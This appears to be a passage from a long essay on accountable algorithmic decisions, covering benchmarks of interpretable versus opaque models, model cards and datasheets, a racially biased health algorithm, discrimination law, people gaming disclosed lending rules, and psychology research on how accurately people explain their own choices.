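Rudin had a stake in this result, but independent tests support it. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 tabular datasets, which are arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. They measured yes-or-no predictions by AUC. In lending, for example, AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults than to a randomly chosen one who repays. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

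| Dataset | Linear model | Additive model (EBM) | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 |

On FICO's data, the additive model ranks 799 of every 1,000 such pairs correctly and the best model ranks 801, a difference few applicants would notice. The gap is much larger for Polish bankruptcies, where the additive model gets 36 pairs in 1,000 wrong and the best model only 19. A plain linear model, which is simpler and closer to a points card, does noticeably worse than the additive model on most of these datasets.

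### Pneumonia and asthma

A model can be accurate overall and still make dangerous mistakes. In the 1990s, researchers tried several methods of predicting deaths among 14,199 pneumonia patients, using 46 facts about each patient. 10.86% of the patients died, and a neural network predicted these deaths best. But a separate program that learned rules from the same data produced a misleading rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same pattern, along with others they could not see, so they decided not to use it on patients.

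In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with terms for pairs of inputs, and found it about as accurate as the best complex methods they tested. The model also learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia, but doctors could see the asthma term and correct it without disturbing the rest of the model. This is strong evidence for interpretable models, because the mistake would have improved the model's score in accuracy tests on the same records. However, an interpretable model does not prevent such mistakes, and someone with medical knowledge still has to look at the terms and recognise that one makes no sense.

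### Benchmarks since 2025

Rudin argued against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in 2018, when strong rivals to simple models for tabular data included boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Developers have since introduced tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. They can then make predictions about a new table from some rows with the answers filled in. These models are highly accurate, but nobody can follow how they work.

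TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A lead of 400 points means a method should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. Erickson and colleagues also measure how much lower the best method's error is than each method's, averaged over all the datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings at the end of October 2026, when the benchmark covered 99 methods.

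| Method | Elo, October 2026 | Shortfall, June 2025 | Shortfall, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 31% | 34% |
| Additive model (EBM) | 1,254 | 14% | 21% |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 1,400 | 8% | 17% |
| Highest-rated method at the time | 1,957 | 6% | 4% |

The method with the highest Elo rating in 2026 was a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular. Its lead over the additive model implies that it would win on about 57 datasets for every one it lost. Elo exaggerates the practical difference, because beating a rival by 0.002 counts as much as beating it by 0.2. But the shortfall, which does measure the size of the gap, has grown. As of 2026, it is no longer safe to assume that an additive model is about as accurate as the best alternative, even for tabular data.

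The average also hides large differences between datasets. In the 2025 tests by Erickson and colleagues, the additive model's typical error was about 80% larger than the best model's when predicting the noise from an aircraft wing section, and 45% larger on a dataset about the structure of proteins. These are physical measurements, where inputs can interact strongly and luck probably matters less than in lending. On a dataset about whether someone would be a good customer, the additive model had the highest average score. But the individual scores for credit date from 2025, and the newest foundation models may have widened those gaps too.

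A small gap in accuracy can affect many people. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, that would mean 200 to 400 fewer mistakes.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but they didn't include opaque models, so their results don't show whether interpretable models are less accurate. Additive models and short mathematical formulas were best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, so a developer who tries only one kind of simple model may miss a better one. *FlagGAM* (2026) compared an additive model made of simple rules with combinations of many decision trees. At classification, the additive model performed about as well as other additive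 and rule-based models, but only a version that passed its rules to a large collection of trees came close to the best tree-based methods. The additive model was also less accurate than combinations of trees at predicting Californian house prices and wine quality.

Most of these benchmarks also test models on rows from the same table they learned from. But a lender has to predict what future applicants will do, and a hospital may buy a model built from another hospital's patients. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such cases. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on the foundation model of that name, carefully tuned neural networks still did best on later data and unseen groups, although the foundation model matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. The 41 methods that Cheng and colleagues list for BeyondArena include linear models but no additive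 ones, so it is still unclear whether additive models would lose less accuracy than opaque ones when conditions change.

### Images, text and language models

The inputs in a photograph are pixels, and a short list of them is not enough to distinguish one species of sparrow from another. Ramachandram and colleagues expect the gap in accuracy between simple and complex models to be larger for data like this, with many inputs and subtle patterns. Rudin still hopes for interpretable models of images, and describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical parts from its training photos. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of others in the training photos. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. It is only partly interpretable, because people can see which comparisons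 produced the answer but not how the network calculated that two heads were similar.

Free text raises a similar problem. A lender could use a language model to read applicants' letters and record whether each one mentions losing a job, then feed the answer into a points card. Anyone could follow the card, but not how the model got the answer from the letter. Nobody has found a simple equivalent for the language model itself, which has billions of parameters and can answer questions on almost any subject.

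Rudin's rule would allow opaque models for these tasks, because no interpretable model performs as well. Users of those models then have to rely on testing and post-hoc explanations. Testing can miss a lot. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the state of the patient's lungs. Such a network could become much less accurate when a hospital bought new equipment. Rudin accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this fault.

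### Size, poor proxies and secrecy

Simple kinds of model can become too large to follow. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that additive models are easy to interpret only if they are simple enough, and that even fairly simple models are hard to interpret when a problem has more than two possible outcomes. An additive model of the pneumonia data could have 46 curves and up to 1,035 terms for pairs of inputs. Rudin answers that a large model can still give each person a short reason. If a lender refuses anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions, it only has to tell each applicant which condition they met. This helps applicants, but an auditor would still have to read the whole list. A readable model also doesn't guarantee careful reading. In one experiment, people who saw a clear model were worse at noticing its mistakes.

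A model can also be easy to read but have inputs that don't mean what they seem to. In the pneumonia data, asthma was a proxy for aggressive treatment. The rule list for defendants relies on criminal records and predicts arrests, not crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents may have longer records than people elsewhere who behave the same way, and the rules would not show this. The patterns in a model can also depend on how it was fitted, as *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* showed by fitting additive models to the same data with different methods. Interpretable models make such problems easier to discuss, but finding them requires knowing where the data came from.

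The commercial objection is that companies earn money from secrecy. A firm that charges courts for each risk score could lose its business if anyone could use a free three-rule list. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it publicly, but admits that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from building useful systems. When a public score is equally accurate, the objection justifies changing how governments pay for models rather than making a defendant accept a secret score.

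Interpretable models take more work to build. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train, and many organisations have nobody with the skills to build interpretable models. Rudin thinks the extra work is worthwhile when a flawed model could keep someone in prison. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to create an interpretable model, so they cannot know what they would lose by using one.

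### A fair test of accuracy

Researchers could settle the question for a particular decision by building a range of models from the same data, from a points card through additive models to a foundation model, and putting equal effort into each. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. It cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Independent researchers should do the tuning because journals, as Rudin notes, often reject papers that find little difference between methods, which gives authors a reason to neglect competing methods.

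The researchers should limit the size of the simple models in advance and check that the intended users can follow them. They should then test every model on later cases and on cases from other places, and count the mistakes that matter, such as good borrowers refused and bad loans approved. A lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse, to see whether they repay. Everyone should also agree beforehand how large a difference matters, which means choosing ε. A gap of ten mistakes per 10,000 loans might be acceptable in exchange for a model that applicants can check, but the same gap in cancer diagnoses might not be.

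Even this test would not cover one of Rudin's main arguments if the researchers used a fixed dataset. When Rudin worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came from understanding the results, which helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had recorded it. In a better experiment, two teams would start with the same raw records, only one could use opaque models, and both could correct their data before testing their models on new cases.

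Rudin also makes a weaker proposal that would routinely produce some of this evidence. Organisations could still introduce opaque models, but they would have to report how accurate interpretable models are for the same task.

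## The case for publishing performance and data

Rudin's weaker proposal would require developers to publish test results for interpretable models alongside results for their own. Some researchers go further and argue that the most useful things to disclose are what a system is for, what data it learned from, and how well it works for different groups of people, whether or not anyone can follow the model. With this information, a hospital could avoid buying a system that works poorly for its patients, and a regulator could decide which lenders to investigate.

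### What an average can hide

Suppose a lender tests its model on 10,000 past applicants from two groups.

| | Applicants | Correct decisions | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 9,000 | 8,280 | 720 | 92% |
| **Group B** | 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 72% |
| **Everyone** | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

The lender could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, although the model is wrong about people in group B three and a half times as often as about people in group A. The average also gives developers a poor incentive, because raising group A's accuracy by one percentage point would add 90 correct decisions, as many as raising group B's by nine points.

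Gaps of this size occur in real products. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a test of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from photographs. The systems were almost perfect for lighter-skinned men, but had error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women.

Looking at one characteristic at a time can miss such a gap. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and other black women lost a discrimination case against General Motors because the company hired many women as secretaries and many black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were black men. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) use this case to argue that developers should also report results for combinations of characteristics, such as race and gender.

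However, results are less certain for smaller groups. With 1,000 people in group B, the margin of error on the 72% is about three percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 50 people with the same accuracy, it would be about 12 points. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to publish margins of error too.

### Model cards and datasheets

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a card of one or two pages. Its nine sections would cover the model's basic details, its intended use, factors that might affect its performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on intended use would also name unsuitable uses, like a warning label on a toy.

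"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists judging emotions as an unsuitable use, because the people who labelled the training photos recorded only whether a face looked as if it was smiling. It also reports different kinds of mistake separately. When the model detected a smile, it was wrong more often for older men than for other groups, and it missed more real smiles among men in general. This distinction would matter in lending, where wrongly refusing a good borrower harms the borrower and wrongly approving a bad one mostly harms the lender.

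Datasheets do the same job for data. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics and test results. Their questions cover seven stages in a dataset's life: its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, recommended uses, distribution, and maintenance. If a dataset describes people, its creators should state which groups it covers and in what proportions, whether individuals could be identified, and whether they consented. Gebru and colleagues didn't want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped the questions would make creators notice problems while they could still fix them.

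Developers have taken up the idea, at least in form. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models, has adopted model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded models. But Smith and colleagues cite an audit of a similar number of cards that found the information was often thin and uneven.

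A card's accuracy also depends on the honesty of the person who writes it. Mitchell and colleagues admit this, and doubt that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommend outside audits in addition to cards.

The system cards that companies publish with large language models grew out of this idea, but they also describe the safeguards around a model, such as filters for dangerous requests.

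| | Model card as proposed in 2019 | Typical system card in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | One or two pages | Dozens of pages, and sometimes hundreds |
| **The model's task** | Narrow, such as detecting smiles | Almost anything involving text or code |
| **Main tests** | Error rates for different groups of people | Dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and bad behaviour, such as deceiving users |
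| **Training data** | As much detail as for the test data, where possible | A general description |

The newer tests cover risks that a smile detector doesn't pose. They would be of little use to someone refused a loan, because the developer of a general model can't measure its error rate in lending without knowing how a lender will use it. The lender would have to test the model on its own applicants and publish the results. System cards also haven't made developers more open overall. Smith and colleagues cite a Stanford index that scores developers of such models on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and training data remained especially opaque.

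### A health algorithm with the wrong target

Many American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms at a large teaching hospital, using records for 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

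The algorithm did not use race as an input. But among patients whose scores were at the cut-off for the top 3%, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The developers had chosen the wrong thing for the algorithm to predict. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. This probably seemed reasonable, because sicker patients usually cost more. However, black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm correctly predicted these lower costs, and so ranked black patients as less needy.

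A model card that gave only the algorithm's accuracy for each race would have made it look fair, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were, which the algorithm was not built to predict. Someone who knew only that it was built to predict costs could at least have suspected the problem, without seeing any code.

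The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer confirmed the bias using its own data on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In those data, black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this difference by 84%.

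The case strongly supports disclosing an algorithm's target and checking outcomes beyond it. It also shows why a public summary may not be enough, since the researchers needed individual medical records, which no hospital could publish.

### Why discrimination may be easier to prove

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, a member of that team, had also co-written *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019). He and his co-authors argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved than when people decide alone. They accept that nobody can reliably tell what a complex program will do by reading its code, but investigators can run the program and examine the choices people made when they built it.

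American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another, without a good enough business reason. Both can be hard to prove against a human manager, who may lie or not know what influenced a decision. Statistics often can't settle the matter either. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might have been relevant, there may be no two candidates similar enough to compare.

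With a stored model, an investigator can make as many comparisons as they need by taking a rejected candidate's file, changing one fact, and running the model again. Researchers have tested employers in a similar way by sending them pairs of invented résumés, but they can't make a manager judge the same application twice without remembering the first time.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores each applicant, from the trainer, which produces the screener from past data. People tend to confuse the two. Once people have chosen the target, the possible inputs, the data and the training method, the screener follows mechanically, so any discrimination by it must come from those choices. Suppose a firm wants fewer saleswomen and knows that women with children arrive late more often. It could have the screener trained to predict punctuality instead of sales. If the firm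 has always promoted people for their sales, its performance reviews would contradict its explanation for the new target.

A dishonest developer could hide a penalty for women in the code. An outside expert with the same data, inputs and target could train a new model. If it was much more accurate than the firm's, the firm would have to explain why.

None of this is possible unless the firm keeps the right records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to keep them, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect.

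| What the firm must keep | What an investigator could then check |
|---|---|
| The target | Whether the firm chose a reasonable outcome to predict, and how other targets would have affected each group |
| All the inputs it offered to the trainer | Whether it left out information that would have helped one group |
| The training data | Whether the past cases were representative |
| The training method | Whether an honest attempt would have produced a more accurate model |
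| The finished model | How its decisions change when one fact about a person changes |

Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, retrain so often that their owners may not keep every version. Storing them all would be expensive, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress made firms keep records of every transaction in the vast market for swaps, a type of financial contract. Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity* acknowledges that companies will also resist revealing how their algorithms work. Giving the records to courts and regulators instead of the public would address much of that objection.

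Changing one fact at a time can miss discrimination that works through substitutes. If the lender's model has no input for race, changing an applicant's race will never change the result, even if the model uses postcodes as a substitute. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise that a model can discriminate in this way. To detect it, investigators would need to compare results across whole groups, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

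That requires knowing who belongs to each group, which firms may not know. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages. Kleinberg and colleagues show that ignoring race can disadvantage black applicants. Using data on American students, they simulated college admissions with models that predicted grades, and held the share of admitted students with low grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of those admitted by a model that ignored race, but 19% of those admitted by one that could use it, because test scores and other records predicted grades differently for black and white students. The US Supreme Court has since ruled against considering race in admissions, so a college could not lawfully use the second model. The simulation is still a good reason to give auditors data on race, even where models are not allowed to use it.

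The argument is convincing, but it assumes that the algorithm is well documented. A firm that deletes its training data, or buys a secret model from a supplier, may be as hard to investigate as a prejudiced manager. If an employee can overrule the model, the employee's reasons for doing so remain obscure, although a log would at least record when it happened.

### What group figures leave out

The 72% figure for group B could support a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit on behalf of the whole group, but it can't replace reasons for individual decisions. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a related concern that cards may suit developers and regulators better than the people affected by a model.

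Test results also go out of date. Borrowers who repaid reliably when jobs were plentiful may not do so in a recession. Kleinberg and colleagues borrow the term "zombie predictions" for the output of models trained on conditions that no longer exist. They worry particularly about public agencies, which often buy models from outside firms and can't afford to update them. An old card can also understate how well an updated model performs. Mitchell and colleagues tested the first and fifth versions of a Google tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The first performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth treated them much more evenly. A reader needs to know which version a card describes and when the developer tested it.

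Privacy and trade secrets also limit what developers can publish about training data. The toxicity tool's data was proprietary, so its card described the data only in general terms. Mitchell and colleagues accept this, but ask developers to publish at least the proportions of different groups in the data. This is a sensible minimum for the public, provided an auditor can see the rest.

### How people adapt to published rules

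Companies often say that if they reveal how a model works, people will game it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment in Kenya that measured how much damage this does. The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones. It imitated the apps that many Kenyans use to borrow money, which base loan sizes partly on a customer's calls and texts. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they paid people according to what the app guessed about them. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, for using a phone like someone with a high income.

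Some participants saw only the challenge, while others also saw the rule and could move sliders on the screen to see how different behaviour would change their payment. An example rule in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) started at 200 shillings, subtracted one shilling for every ten texts sent and another for every ten evening texts, and added five for every ten calls made.

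The researchers had already paid people to change one habit at a time, to learn how easily they could fake each one. In their model, each extra text or call is more trouble than the one before, and people stop when the trouble outweighs the reward. This gives

extra actions = reward per action ÷ cost of faking

where the cost of faking measures how quickly the trouble grows. The estimated cost was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A reward of 0.48 cents per action would therefore produce about 14 extra texts but only one extra call.

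A standard rule doesn't account for this difference and uses whatever best predicted income before anyone had a reason to cheat. Björkegren and colleagues also trained rules that anticipated cheating and gave less weight to habits that are easy to fake. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, the adjusted rule for income reduced the penalty for each text sent from about 0.4 cents to 0.1 cents.

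Disclosure made the standard rules perform 23% worse, while the adjusted rules, which were designed for openness, lost only 9.3%. Secret rules can also be exploited. Björkegren and colleagues recount how a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's secret rules and took $30,000 in a day.

The exact percentages may not apply to a real lender. The app was bad at guessing incomes even before anyone tried to game it, and the disclosed rules used no more than three habits. People might also try harder for a large loan than for $10. More importantly, making extra calls doesn't make anyone richer, while paying off debts makes people safer borrowers. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for inputs that people can change without changing the outcome the model predicts.

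Publishing an algorithm's target, a description of its data and its error rates for each group reveals much less about how to cheat than publishing its rule does. The risk of gaming is therefore a weak excuse for a lender to withhold its error rates.

### Seeing a system without being able to change it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the assumption that people who can see inside a system can hold it to account. An organisation changes its behaviour after exposure only if it has something to fear, such as a fine or the loss of customers. If nothing happens after a disclosure, people may become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency can burden individuals, who must find, understand and act on the information, often with no power to do so. They would rather examine the whole arrangement of people, institutions and technology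 than look only inside the algorithm.

Suppose the lender publishes its table, which shows that the model is wrong about 28% of group B. Applicants in group B could go to another lender, unless the others use the same model, but they can't make this lender retrain its model. A regulator could, if it had the legal power and enough staff to use it. In the hospital case, the algorithm improved because researchers had access to the records and the developer chose to cooperate. The patients it had ranked too low could not have arranged either, and most of them probably never knew they had a score.

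## How well people explain their own decisions

People who argue for holding humans and algorithms to one standard accept that people's explanations of their own decisions are imperfect, but consider them good enough. Psychologists have studied how accurate these explanations are since at least the 1930s. They usually secretly control something that influences people's choices, then ask them why they chose as they did.

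### Plausible reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reviewed research on how well people explain their own decisions and added experiments of their own. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

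In another experiment, closer to a real decision, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced them. People who never saw the file guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

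| Rating | Match between readers' explanations and the real influences | Match between readers' explanations and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

These figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The readers explained their intelligence ratings well, but their other explanations had almost nothing to do with what had influenced them. The outsiders gave much the same answers as the readers every time. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a decision mostly work out what would plausibly cause a decision like that, so they are right when the plausible cause is also the real one.

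The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five facts, so it can't show how well any one reader understood her own ratings. The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests, and found clear signs of self-knowledge when they reanalysed the job-applicant data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics look for the wrong thing, because introspection should reveal the process of deciding, not the psychological causes behind it. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it offers little help to refused applicants who want to know what caused the decision.

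Nisbett and Wilson expected trained professionals to be better at explaining their decisions. Researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight they gave to different pieces of evidence, and compared the answers with the weights implied by their judgments. The two differed seriously, but almost every study found some match. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the professionals were remembering rules they had learned in training. It hardly matters to a refused borrower whether a loan officer looked inward or remembered the lending manual, as long as the reason given is correct. But it may not be correct if the decision was influenced by something the manual doesn't mention.

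### Defending a choice they never made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to test people's explanations of their choices. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the one they had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

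People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps immediately, and at most 26% by the end of the experiment. Some justified their choice with a feature that only the face they had rejected had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they preferred dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as the ones people gave for their real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar result for shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

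However, people who don't report a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured the pupils of people making similar choices on a computer, in two experiments with 64 participants. Their pupils widened even after swaps they didn't report, which suggests that many people notice and keep quiet. But pupils might also widen without the person being aware of anything wrong, and in one experiment only 11 people provided data on swaps they had never reported.

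People also report swaps more readily when they have less confidence in the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues faked a computer crash during an experiment and sent in an actor to fix it. When the actor seemed incompetent, 44% of participants reported the next swap, compared with 11% when he seemed competent. The difference was no longer significant by the last swap. The paper also cites a 2013 study in which people normally detected 33% of swaps, but detected 80% after an interview that helped them recall how they had chosen.

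These findings are good evidence against the idea that most people don't know what they chose. They are less reassuring about explanations, because someone who notices the swap and defends the wrong face anyway is giving a reason they know to be false, perhaps out of politeness. An official who has to defend a manager's decision might do the same.

### What recruiters and judges leave out

Choosing between faces has no consequences, so field studies of real decisions matter more. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names typical of either white or black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. In the larger study by Kline, Rose and Walters, the researchers sent more than 80,000 applications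 to 108 companies. Black-sounding names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, with big differences between employers.

Employers don't give an applicant's name as the reason for a rejection. If the 2004 figures held for 1,000 black applicants, about 32 would miss a call that they would have received with a white-sounding name. Each could get a believable rejection letter about experience or qualifications, and nobody could identify the 32 from the letters. The researchers did not ask recruiters to explain their decisions, so the results can't show whether the recruiters were hiding their reasons or didn't know them.

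Judges' decisions also seem to depend on things they don't mention. Jens Ludwig and Mullainathan reported in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024) that an algorithm could help predict which defendants a judge would jail before trial, using only their police photographs. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. The researchers then asked people to compare artificial faces that the algorithm scored differently and describe what had changed. The changes included how well groomed and how heavy the face looked, and judges were more lenient towards defendants who looked well groomed or had heavier faces. Neither race nor the facial features that psychologists had already studied explained the pattern, and people with experience of the courts had not known about it.

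This resembles Zerilli and colleagues' example of the well-dressed loan applicant, but it doesn't prove that grooming itself sways judges. A dishevelled defendant may also be drunk or homeless, and a judge could openly cite either as a reason to expect the defendant won't return to court. Ludwig and Mullainathan present their findings as hypotheses for further testing. Still, if a judge's written reasons list only the charge and criminal record, they probably leave out something that affects who goes to jail.

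### Reasons as commitments

In 2022, the philosopher Uwe Peters accepted much of this evidence but argued that it does not make people as opaque as machines. When people state a reason, they commit themselves to acting on it, and others criticise them if they don't. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate because of their accent but cites a lack of work experience. The recruiter may then feel bound to reject other candidates with as little experience. The stated reason, though false at first, becomes a better guide to what the recruiter will do next.

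A separate program that explains an opaque model has no such effect on the model. If the program wrongly attributes a prediction to age, it will stay wrong until a developer notices. Peters also worries that explanations designed to sound like human reasons will mislead people into assuming that the system has made the commitment a person would have made.

Peters relies on follow-up studies of choice blindness. In one of these, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between pairs of faces and explained some of their choices, sometimes after the face they had chosen was secretly swapped for the other. When they later saw the same pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93% of the time if there had been no swap, but only 44% of the time after a swap they had not noticed. They therefore switched to the face they had defended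 after just over half of the unnoticed swaps, a real effect but a weaker commitment than Peters's account of the study suggests.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether misleading people about their own answers can have a lasting effect on their political attitudes. They asked 140 people how far they agreed with various policies, then secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own.

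| Answers on the opposite side from the person's original view | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted the change | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, but the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Never altered | 11% | 12% |

Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the others also had to explain them. Explaining an altered answer made people's views shift about ten points further on a 100-point scale, measured a few minutes later. This is the best evidence for Peters's view, and Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern again with 232 people. But after a week, most of the altered answers that people had accepted no longer matched their views. Strandberg and colleagues also cite an experiment with faces in which the effect had disappeared within a week.

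These experiments show that some people stick to a choice they have defended when they meet the same question again. Peters's argument depends on people applying the same reason to new cases, which neither study tested. An official's decisions also differ greatly from these experiments. Officials might be more consistent than students because they keep records, work with colleagues who remember what they said, and may face an appeal. But they also have stronger motives to make exceptions.

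Peters also argues that people rarely accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, so most people must be acting consistently with them. This argument is weak wherever nobody compares the cases. A candidate told they lack experience doesn't know whether the recruiter later hired somebody with less, so they can't complain of inconsistency. Even if the recruiter keeps to the stated reason, that does nothing for a candidate who was actually rejected because of their accent. It is more useful to a candidate who gains the missing experience and applies again.

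A doctor may recognise an illness at a glance and be unable to say how, but the habit may have started as conscious reasoning that teachers corrected. Peters points out that this can make a doctor's opaque judgment less worrying than a model's, but also acknowledges that people can absorb prejudices in the same way.

### Why human decisions feel easier to understand

People seem to overrate how well they understand other people's decisions. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, ran three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Participants rated their understanding of how a judge, recruiter or radiologist makes a decision, or of how an algorithm does the same job. Some gave their rating straight away, while others first had to explain the process in detail.

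| Average rating (1 to 7) | Before explaining | After explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process lowered people's confidence in both cases, but much more for the human deciders. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is because people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume the judge does something similar. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are very bad at judging who will reoffend. Those participants' ratings for the judge fell by only 0.48 points when they tried to explain the process, compared with 1.38 points among participants who had read that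 the task was easy.

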